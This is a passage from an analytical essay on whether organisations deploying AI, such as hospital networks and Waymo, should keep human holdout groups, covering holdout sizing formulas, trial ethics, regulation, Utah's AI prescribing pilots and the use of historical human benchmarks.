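N is the total number of people, and n is the number in the holdout. The other N − n people get the retrained score. The average cost per person is k₁ without the score and k₂(n) with it, where cost can be anything the hospital wants to reduce, such as cases of a disease. The cost with the score depends on n because a score trained on more people is more accurate.

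Each person added to the holdout loses the benefit of the score, which is worth k₁ − k₂(n), but makes the score slightly better for everyone else. At first that improvement outweighs the loss, but the improvement from each added person shrinks as the holdout grows. The best size is where the two are equal.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is such a size if four conditions hold:

- The cost per person without the score doesn't depend on the size of the holdout.
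- More training data always makes the score more useful.
- Each additional person improves it by less than the one before.
- A score trained on enough people is better than no score, and one trained on very few is worse.

The first condition could fail if doctors use what they have learned from the score when treating holdout patients, or if a small holdout gives them too little practice working without it.

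In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' worked example, a region with about 80,000 pregnancies a year retrains the pre-eclampsia score every five years, so N is about 400,000. The holdout that minimises the expected number of women who develop pre-eclampsia has 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), with about 8,172 cases expected over the five years. They didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with training.

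The holdout is 2.6% of all the women over the five years, but it wouldn't be spread evenly across them. Women in the holdout should join as close as possible to the date of retraining so that their data are up to date. If they all joined in the final year, they would be about an eighth of that year's pregnancies.

The exact size matters little. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves, gave a best holdout size of 13,313 women, with 8,164 expected cases, eight fewer than the first method. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the holdout slightly too large rather than slightly too small, because a score trained on too few people can quickly become much worse for everyone who gets it.

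This holdout of 10,271 women is meant for retraining the score and is probably too small to prove that the score benefits patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues put the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score at 2.35% in one calculation and 2.2% in another. Combined with the 8,172 expected cases, these rates imply that the score lowers a woman's risk by about 0.32 or 0.16 percentage points. By the power formula, detecting a reduction of 0.32 points would take about 18,000 women, and detecting one of 0.16 points would take about 65,000. Withholding the score from the women in the holdout would lead to about 32 or 17 extra cases, respectively.

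### Choosing the better option for everyone

Marketers often try two versions of an email on small random groups and then send the better one to everybody else. Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, calculate how large the test should be to make the most profit in total, counting both the people in the test and those who come after it. If neither version looks more promising beforehand, the best number of people in each group is

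n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²] − (3/4)(s/σ)².

N is again the total number of people. The noise, s, is the standard deviation of the outcome among people who get the same version. The standard deviation of the versions' true averages is σ, which the marketer can estimate from past tests. If σ is large, one version is probably much better than the other, and a small test will usually identify the better one.

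The best test grows roughly with the square root of N. Each person added to the test might get the worse version, so the cost of testing rises in proportion to n. A larger test also reduces the expected loss from choosing the wrong version for everyone else. It makes mistakes rarer, and the mistakes that remain are less serious, because they mostly involve versions that are nearly equal. Each of these effects is proportional to about 1/√n, so the expected loss per person is proportional to 1/n, and the loss for the whole population is proportional to N/n. The total cost is then roughly

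a·n + b·N/n,

where a and b are constants. This is lowest when the two parts are equal, at n = √(bN/a). With four times as many people, the best test is only about twice as large, so the share of people in it halves. The best holdout for retraining also grows with √N if the score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, for much the same reason.

In Feit and Berman's example of a website with 100,000 visitors, the best test shows each version of a page to 2,284 people and chooses the worse version 10% of the time. A standard significance test would need 18,468 people in each group. It would make fewer mistakes, but the site would get 476 fewer clicks overall because more visitors would see the worse page during the test. In an example from online advertising, where purchases vary a lot between customers, the population is one million. A standard test would need 4.8 million people per group,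 while the profit-maximising test needs 11,391.

When one option is likely to be better from the start, the groups should differ in size. From a retailer's 30 past catalogue tests, Feit and Berman calculate that the best test for 100,000 customers would send the catalogue to 1,884 people and withhold it from 588. An organisation with good evidence that its AI does better than people could justify a small human group in the same way.

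But a 10% chance of choosing the worse option is much easier to accept for a web page than for intensive care. Feit and Berman say other approaches are warranted where deploying an inferior treatment would have serious consequences, as in clinical trials.

The two formulas can give very different holdout sizes for the hospital network. Suppose the network thinks that the true death rates with and without the AI each have a standard deviation of 1 point around the same expected value, so σ is 0.01 and s is about 0.3. Feit and Berman's formula gives 970 patients per group if the decision will affect 10,000 patients, about 4,100 for 100,000, and about 47,000 for 10 million. The power formula gives 7,100 in every case, because it limits the risk of a wrong conclusion regardless of how many people the conclusion will affect. In a small hospital, a holdout of 7,100 would put most patients in the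 test and leave few to benefit from the result. For a national health service, 7,100 may be too few, since even a small mistake would affect millions.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the hospital will continue using the score, and they calculate how to keep it accurate with the least harm. They don't compare using the score with dropping it.

### When to stop and when to start again

A holdout meant to prove a benefit should stop at the size or number of events fixed in advance. If evaluators check the results every few months and stop as soon as they are significant, each check is another chance for luck to produce a false positive. For an AI that has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Evaluators who want to be able to stop early can set a stricter threshold for each check, so that the overall risk stays at 5%.

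Feit and Berman's test also has a definite end, which they consider an advantage because the company can then stop maintaining the losing version. They compare it with a method that never formally stops but keeps moving people towards whichever version is doing better. On the website, that method would gain 136 more clicks. If a hospital network used it and the AI did well, the human group would shrink to almost nothing. That would be fine if the answer never changed, but if a new drug or a software update changed it, the network would have few patients left in the human group to detect the change.

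Holdouts for retraining must be renewed for each update. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), whether a hospital needs one depends on drift, meaning changes in patients' underlying risks, and on performativity. A score that fits well can usually stay as it is if there is no drift, and the hospital can retrain it on ordinary records if there is no performativity. The paper also notes that performativity is unavoidable where ignoring a score has severe consequences. Those are the settings where it is most dangerous to withhold the score or let it become inaccurate.

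Proof of benefit can also go out of date. A network that finds a 1-point advantage has compared only that year's AI and clinicians, so it should consider a new holdout after a major update, a new treatment or a large change in the kind of patients it admits. Without such a change, repeating the full test every year would probably only confirm what the network already knows, and each repeat would lead to about 71 more deaths if the AI is still better.

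A small permanent holdout is a possible compromise. With 1,000 holdout patients a year and a human death rate of 10%, the network would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the AI and human death rates of 2.8 × √(0.09 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.7 percentage points, within a year. It would probably notice if the AI's death rate rose to 13%, but it could easily miss a rise to 11%. If the AI's death rate stayed 1 percentage point below the human rate, the holdout would lead to about 10 additional deaths a year. It would also keep some doctors in practice, so the network could expand the holdout to 7,100 patients without first rebuilding a human service.

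## Is it fair to keep a holdout, and who would have to do it?

If a hospital network's AI lowers the death rate by one percentage point, a permanent holdout of 1,000 patients a year leads to about ten extra deaths a year. A relative of one of the ten could object that the network knows the AI is better, that withholding it harms particular people, and that they get nothing in return. If all three claims are true, it is hard to see how the holdout could be fair. But each claim is true in some settings and false in others.

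### Does anyone know that the AI is better?

Doctors who run trials face the same objection whenever they give half of their patients an older treatment. The usual answer is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman gave the idea its most widely used form in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). He argued that the expert community as a whole has to be undecided, even if individual doctors have a preference. Almost every doctor leans one way or the other, so a trial that required undecided doctors could hardly begin. Under Freedman's standard, a doctor who favours the AI can enrol patients in good conscience, because equally well-informed colleagues favour the alternative.

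By this standard, many hospital AIs would qualify for a holdout when first switched on, because trials of such systems have had mixed results. Waymo's driverless cars probably would not, because they are so much safer than human drivers that it would be hard to justify requiring randomly selected people to ride with a human driver.

Equipoise can also return after a trial has ended it. If a new drug arrives that clinicians might use better than the AI does, experts can reasonably disagree again about which is better. But a change reopens the question only if it is large enough to plausibly reverse the AI's lead. One new drug could eliminate a lead of one percentage point, whereas almost nothing except a seriously faulty update would eliminate a lead like Waymo's.

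Once nobody works without the AI, expert opinion is also less well informed. Clinicians may be confident that the AI is better only because nobody has checked for five years. A company can keep claiming to know the answer if it never collects the evidence, so confidence alone shouldn't count against a holdout. The network should ask what evidence the confidence is based on, and whether it came from AI and medicine similar to today's.

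Equipoise can't justify every holdout, though. Freedman also required that a trial be capable of settling the question. A holdout of 7,100 patients meets that condition because it could detect a one-point difference, but a permanent holdout of 1,000 a year might not. A permanent holdout also continues after the experts have made up their minds, in case the answer changes. Its defenders need a different argument, and Franklin Miller and Howard Brody made one in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003). They argued that researchers, unlike doctors, don't owe people the best available treatment, but must not exploit participants or expose them to risks out of proportion to the value of the knowledge. On this view, a small permanent holdout could be acceptable if it is useful enough, but consent becomes more important.

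### Who is harmed, and do they get nothing?

Before the network draws lots, each of its 100,000 patients has a 1% chance of entering the holdout, where the risk of death is one percentage point higher. The plan therefore adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk of death. After the draw, only the 1,000 people in the holdout face the added risk. About ten of them will die who would have lived with the AI, but the network can never learn which ones, because nobody can observe how each patient would have fared with it. Drawing lots is still fairer than withholding the AI from, say, the hospital with the poorest patients, who would then bear the risk every year.

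The claim that people in the holdout get nothing in return is the weakest of the three. If the AI has become worse than clinicians, they get better care than the patients treated with it. In the earlier scenario with the new drug, about five fewer people die in a holdout of 1,000 than would have died under the AI. Many people in the holdout will also need care again. A woman who goes without the pre-eclampsia score in one pregnancy may have a better score in the next, partly thanks to her own data. Everyone who uses a well-tested AI also benefits from the people who were in earlier holdouts. But none of this helps the patient who dies in the holdout, so the network can't defend the holdout as a fair exchange for each individual.

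### What happens without one

The case for a holdout is that it harms only a few people, while an undetected error reaches everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make this argument about retraining risk scores and conclude that not having a holdout can be unethical. They support the argument with a proof about how total harm grows with population size, counting harm from inaccurate scores and from going without a score.

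If the hospital leaves the score alone while patients' risks drift, or retrains it on records that its own predictions have distorted, harm grows at least in proportion to the number of patients (N), because the score is wrong by some amount for everybody. With a holdout, harm can grow in proportion to only N^(2/3). To achieve this with eight times as many patients, the hospital would hold out twice as many people for each update and update the score twice as often. Four times as many people would go without the score, which is half the previous share of the population. The average harm from the score's errors would also halve, because each version learns from twice as much data and is used for half as long. Total harm would be four times as large instead of eight. The proof applies to large populations, so it doesn't show whether a holdout is worthwhile at a particular small hospital.

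A similar argument applies to a holdout that checks whether the AI still beats clinicians. Suppose new treatments would let clinicians without the AI bring the death rate down to 6%, while the AI's patients continue to die at 9%. About 3,000 patients a year would be dying unnecessarily, but the network would see only a steady 9% in its records and have no reason to suspect a problem. A holdout of 1,000 patients would almost certainly reveal a gap that large within a year. If the network found out one year earlier as a result, it would save about 3,000 lives, whereas the holdout causes ten extra deaths a year while the AI is better. The holdout would be worth having if the chance of such a failure were above roughly 1 in 300 a year. Nobody knows that chance, and a holdout this small would probably miss a gap of one percentage point.

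Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that their argument fails if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. In their mathematics, the harm of leaving someone out is then infinite, so no benefit to others can outweigh it. The hospital has to accept a less accurate score for everyone.

Few organisations act as if withholding AI from patients were always unacceptable. A health network that takes nine months to install its AI, because of limited staff and money, leaves thousands of patients without it in the meantime. If it can accept that, it can't consistently say that leaving out 1,000 people to find out whether the AI works is always wrong. That objection is more convincing for a narrow function whose benefit nobody disputes, such as an alarm that stops a pharmacist from dispensing a fatal dose.

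### Do people object to being in experiments?

People might object to a holdout even if it is fair. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director could print it on their badges, hang it on the wall, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and see which saves more lives. Participants often considered it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone but inappropriate to run an experiment comparing the two. The same thing happened in scenarios about other topics, including the design of self-driving cars, and better-educated participants objected just as much.

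Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed this. In the six studies of *Critical Condition* (2019), people accepted a company's experiment when they accepted every policy in it. When they disliked one policy, they disliked the experiment no more than that policy. In *The minimum mean paradox* (2019), they also explained how averages could make people seem averse to experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates an experiment by the policy they like least, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

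Researchers can test this explanation by asking each person about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Meyer and colleagues did this with 1,955 participants in five further studies, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020). Many participants disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. The averages therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it remains unclear how common the aversion is. Nina Mazar and colleagues argued in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023) that the original finding doesn't extend to experiments in general.

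These studies compared policies that seemed about equally good. A holdout would probably provoke more objections, because it withholds something that everyone else has and that most people may believe is better. If Mislavsky and colleagues are right, the best way to reduce objections is to make the human service one that people would accept for everybody. That means short waits and well-practised doctors, which a useful comparison also needs.

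### Making a holdout fairer

The network could avoid using people without their permission by describing both kinds of care, asking who would accept either, and randomly assigning only those who agree. The result would hold for the volunteers but may be wrong for everyone else, the same problem METR had when developers refused to work without AI. Unconscious patients can't consent. On the roads, a volunteer who agrees to drive also puts pedestrians at risk, and they can't all be asked for their consent.

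Rotation spreads the burden more widely. If the network replaces the 1% in its holdout every month, then over a year 12% of patients each spend one month without the AI. The network could also exempt anyone who has already had a turn. But rotation misses any benefit that builds up over years, as in the blood pressure example.

Compensation works best for inconvenience. A network can reasonably pay people who have to wait three days for a human to read a scan that the AI reads in a minute. Paying people to accept a higher risk of death is more troubling, because the offer will mostly attract those who need the money. Compensating people with extra attention from senior doctors would make the human service better than usual and so make the AI look worse, though it may seem kinder than offering money.

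A hospital network could also let the AI monitor holdout patients in the background and intervene when one is in serious danger. This protects the people in a holdout of a given size, but it can increase the total harm of a test because a smaller difference in outcomes takes more patients to detect. Suppose rescues lower the holdout's death rate from 10% to 9.4%, while the AI's patients still die at 9%. By the power formula, detecting the remaining 0.4-point difference takes about 42,000 holdout patients instead of 7,100, and the test leads to 167 extra deaths instead of 71. Rescue therefore makes most sense where its benefit is already beyond doubt. For example, human drivers in a holdout could keep automatic emergency braking, and the study would then compare the AI with humans who have that braking.

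Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that holdouts are easier to justify where a mistake does little damage and ordinary practice is often good enough, as with tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections. These are sensible places to start, although a good result for tooth decay is weak evidence about intensive care.

In any setting, a board that doesn't answer to the AI's vendor should see the running results and apply the stopping rule. A vendor would have a reason to stop at once if the AI took an early lead, and to wait for more data if it fell behind.

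### What regulators demand

Most current rules require organisations to monitor their AI's performance but not to compare it with human performance.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to monitor them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The article does not specify what the results should be compared with, so a system could pass every check even if clinicians working without it would save more patients. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a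 template for monitoring plans, and it could use the template to ask companies what they are comparing their results with.

In the United States, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It imposed no duties and stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance. Its questions cover performance measures, data sources, the balance between expert review and automated monitoring, and what should trigger a closer look. One is about how to use clinical outcomes when updating a model, but none is about what would have happened to patients without the device. This omission is striking because the agency's own guidance on drug trials explains why a treatment's results mean little without a control group.

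In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's plan to sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The plan could help the FDA decide where a human comparison group is worth keeping, because devices that act alone on serious matters are both the most dangerous and the most likely to displace that group. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports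 that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and commissioned a system to track those in use. Such a system could detect when a device is getting worse, but the FDA would also need data on patients treated without the device to learn whether it beats human care.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to requiring a comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The government must also monitor how the vehicles perform and whether that is consistent with the principles. But the Act doesn't say where the data on human drivers should come from, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a group of human drivers for comparison. This matters little while most cars have human drivers. If nearly all cars drove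 themselves, the government would have to judge them against careful and competent human drivers it could no longer observe.

US federal agencies have somewhat stronger duties when they use AI themselves. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) explain in *The Law of Evaluation* that agencies must test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before deployment, write down the expected benefits, and monitor the systems afterwards. Their contracts with vendors must allow this. These rules make a comparison possible, but the monitoring after deployment mainly tracks changes in how a system works. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should combine monitoring with pilots and randomised trials.

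### Less and less human review in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows that AI can be carefully supervised without a human comparison group. Since autumn 2026, the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI to prescribe acne creams and gels to adults who have not seen a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which human review shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician checks them daily afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

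The state's own account, in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, and the final samples must cover at least 10% of cases. To move beyond the first stage, a company needs physicians to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any condition that should make it stop. After a severe adverse event, every case goes back to human review.

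These are serious safeguards, and they suit a treatment that rarely does lasting harm. But a 10% sample will miss most rare mistakes. If the AI makes two dangerous errors in 1,000 prescriptions, a random tenth of the cases has only about a 19% chance of including at least one. The duty to report adverse events helps if patients notice the harm and connect it with the prescription.

The main measure of success is how often physicians agree with the AI's decisions, rather than how patients fare. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. That is reassuring about safety, but it can't show whether patients' skin clears up sooner than it would have after an ordinary appointment. The reviewing physicians aren't a human comparison group either, because they see the AI's recommendation and every patient's care begins with the AI.

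Utah's earlier pilot, which let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, had the same limitation. About three months after it began, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had left most outcome measures to later phases. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

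Establishing safety first makes sense, but if measuring benefit has to wait until human review has shrunk, the state should set up the comparison group before the human service shrinks too. This would be easy to do for acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy already requires companies to give patients a free consultation with a physician on request. Nolla could send a random tenth of new patients to that physician first, with their consent. After three months, dermatologists could compare photographs of everyone's skin without knowing which kind of care each patient had received. The state's slides list a framework of structured clinical trials among several long-term options for regulating medical AI, so the state may eventually require a trial like this.

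### Who has a reason to keep one?

A vendor that has already sold its AI to everyone has little to gain from a holdout, since a good result would only confirm what its customers believe and a bad one could drive them away. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been boilerplate, but a less careful buyer would have lost the right to test whether the product worked.

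Human review is also expensive. At an illustrative $120 an hour, Nolla's price of $4.99 buys two and a half minutes of a physician's time, so a service at that price can probably grow only if physicians look at fewer and fewer cases. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its own system, though it prevents the company from disclaiming liability for harm. During the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension, saying the state had gone ahead without consulting it and had let financial motives override patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. That answers the accusation against the state, but the companies still have a financial interest in their own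 success.

Hospitals have their own reasons to avoid a holdout. They would have to pay for a second service, and they may fear lawsuits, because the family of someone who died in the holdout can point to the decision to withhold the AI. If the AI has fallen behind what clinicians could achieve, far more people may die, but their families can't show that a clinician would have done better. Each hospital can also hope to learn from a holdout that someone else pays for.

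Companies keep holdouts when the result affects their revenue, as Google and Pandora did to find out how many ads people would tolerate. Health insurers and national health services have a similar interest, since they pay for the AI and for the consequences if it fails. They also have enough patients to spread a holdout across many hospitals. If 50 hospitals jointly ran the holdout of 7,100 patients, each would need only 142. A regulator could make participation a condition of approval for systems that replace human work in serious cases, preferably while the hospitals still employ people who can do that work.

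## Can past human results stand in for the missing group?

A hospital network that kept no holdout can compare the AI only with past human results, and many other organisations will be in the same position. How much to trust the comparison depends on what has changed since people stopped doing the work and on how large the AI's apparent advantage is.

### When old results are good enough

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before AI. Stuart Pocock, in *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976), set out six conditions for using earlier patients as a comparison group:

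- The earlier patients had a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that a control group would get today.
- They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements.
- Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way.
- Important characteristics, such as age and severity of illness, were similarly distributed.
- The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
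- There is no other reason to expect different results.

A network that compares the AI's results with its own clinicians' past results at least meets the condition that both come from the same organisation. The other conditions become harder to meet every year, and the AI itself can cause some of them to fail.

Past results can mislead if the AI changes which patients come in. Suppose clinicians saw 10,000 patients a year, of whom 2,000 were severely ill. Treatment went badly for 30% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones, or 10% overall. Because the AI is quick and cheap, another 10,000 people with mild symptoms now come in who would once have stayed at home. If the AI does exactly as well as the clinicians did, the overall rate falls to 7.5%, and the AI appears to have prevented a quarter of the bad results. Comparing severe and mild cases separately removes the error, but only if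 the old records graded severity in the same way.

What counts as a case can change too. Suppose clinicians found cancer in 100 patients a year, and 40 of them died within five years. The AI finds the same 100 cancers and another 50 so small that they would never have done harm. Forty patients still die, but the death rate among diagnosed patients drops from 40% to 27%.

A change in reporting rules can make past human results unusable for comparison. Until June 2025, companies running driverless cars in the US had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about every crash that caused property damage. A new rule then exempted many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, but not those in which the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. No human crash records use the same criteria, so Waymo (2025) stopped publishing its comparison with human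 drivers for minor crashes.

Even if the cases, definitions and reporting stay the same, people might have got better or worse at the work by now. This change is called the secular trend, and there are two common ways to allow for it.

### Projecting the old trend

In an interrupted time series, analysts fit a line to the results from before the switch, extend it past the switch, and compare the AI's results with the extension. A common version of the model is

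Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ.

Yₜ is the outcome in year t, T is the first year with the AI, and Dₜ is 0 before that year and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, the trend before the AI is b, the AI's immediate effect is c, and the change in trend afterwards is d.

In an earlier example, a network's death rate fell from 11.2% to 10.6% to 10.0% before it switched to AI. Suppose the rate is 9.0%, 8.6% and 8.2% in the first three years with AI. The old trend would have given 9.4%, 8.8% and 8.2%, so the rate starts 0.4 points below the trend (c = −0.4), but the gap shrinks by 0.2 points a year (d = 0.2) and is gone by the third year. Two explanations fit these data equally well. The AI may be falling behind what clinicians would have achieved, or the clinicians may have already made the easy improvements, so that their progress was about to slow anyway.

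The projection also becomes less precise the further ahead it goes. If the human death rate could be falling by anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 points a year, it would be between 9.2% and 9.6% after one year, between 6% and 8% after five, and between 2% and 6% after ten. At 0.6 points a year, it would reach zero after about 17 years. The method is most convincing in the first months after a sudden switch, when the projection covers only a short period.

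### Building a comparison from places without the AI

In synthetic control, analysts find a weighted mix of places without the AI whose past results closely match those of the place that adopts it, then follow the same mix after the adoption. Unlike a projection, this method can account for a new drug that arrives in the same month as the AI, because it uses places that have the drug but not the AI.

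In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller studied California's 1988 tobacco control programme by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states. No single state had a history of cigarette sales like California's, but a mix of about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut matched it very closely. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the mix predicted. A national change in smoking habits couldn't easily explain the gap, because it would have affected the other five states as well.

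The researchers had to exclude states with large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38 to choose from. For a hospital AI, the equivalent pool is the hospitals that still work without it. Each time one switches, the pool shrinks and a close match gets harder to find. After the last one switches, the network still has the weights but no new results to apply them to. Hospitals abroad could serve as the comparison for a while, if their results used to rise and fall with the network's.

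### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo's safety figures are probably the best-documented comparison between an AI and human records. Most cars on the same roads still have human drivers, so Waymo could use a contemporaneous control, but for years its published benchmark came from older records. This makes Waymo a useful test of how well a historical control works.

Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver and had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.91. By June they had driven 271.3 million miles, and their rate was 0.67 against a benchmark of 3.77, again 82% lower.

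The data files Waymo released up to September 2025 have "2022benchmark" in their names. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) said it had compared its cars with human drivers "in the same areas over the same period", which suggests newer human data. But the methodology published with the latest figures still cites the same benchmarks and doesn't give a year. If the benchmark still dates from 2022, it is old for most of the driving, since more than four fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after 2024.

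Waymo adjusts the human records in several ways. The adjustment for location matters most where crash rates vary widely within a city. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown needs a benchmark of 5.6, the rate people would have if they drove where the taxis do. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method Waymo uses to reweight the human rates this way.

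So the benchmark can change even if human driving doesn't. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between the March and June releases, probably because Waymo's cars had spread into quieter districts, although newer human data could have the same effect.

The adjustment for road type is simpler. Waymo leaves out human crashes and miles on freeways, because its own figures cover only surface streets.

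Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark up to June, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars have 82% fewer of those too.

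Past human results also have to be counted in the same unit as the AI's. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count each human-driven car that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

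Some differences remain. For example, people crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't match its driving by time of day because the public records of human mileage are annual averages. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles is much better than just counting them, but doesn't by itself make two groups comparable.

### An independent check

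In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024 with police records of human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They removed the driverless crashes that people wouldn't have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing. To do this, they read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors and a company's name. The answer was yes for only 22% of the 736 crashes involving driverless cars from all companies.

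Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The 81% is close to Waymo's 82%, but the rates behind the two figures are very different. Teoh and colleagues' strict test leaves out many of the minor injuries that Waymo counts, and they didn't correct the human rate for unreported crashes. In Phoenix, this correction accounts for the whole difference between the human benchmarks. Their rate of 1.33 injury crashes per million miles becomes 1.96 after dividing by 0.68, and Waymo uses 1.95. In San Francisco, the same calculation raises their rate from 1.27 to 1.87, but Waymo uses 6.71.

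Location presumably explains most of that gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach makes more sense for a taxi fleet, but it makes the result depend heavily on one adjustment. Replacing 6.71 with 1.87 would reduce Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%, and its overall advantage from 82% to about 71%.

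### Objections to the comparison

Other researchers are less convinced. Zipper (2026) interviewed several of them for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to many of their points.

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument replied that companies must report every serious crash and that anyone can download Waymo's files. Teoh and colleagues have since provided an independent analysis, though they had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. Other companies don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

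Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly addresses this objection, and The Argument points out that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous per mile than the average American road. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage figures for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much the difference in speed limits affects the comparison.

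Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of driverless cars, noted that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is in empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. In the IIHS study, 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car caused injuries or had unknown consequences, compared with 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty one. If the empty cars had carried people and injuries had been equally common, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage on this measure would have shrunk from about 75% to 66%. Empty cars therefore explain some of the advantage, but not most of it. The airbag figures support this conclusion, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

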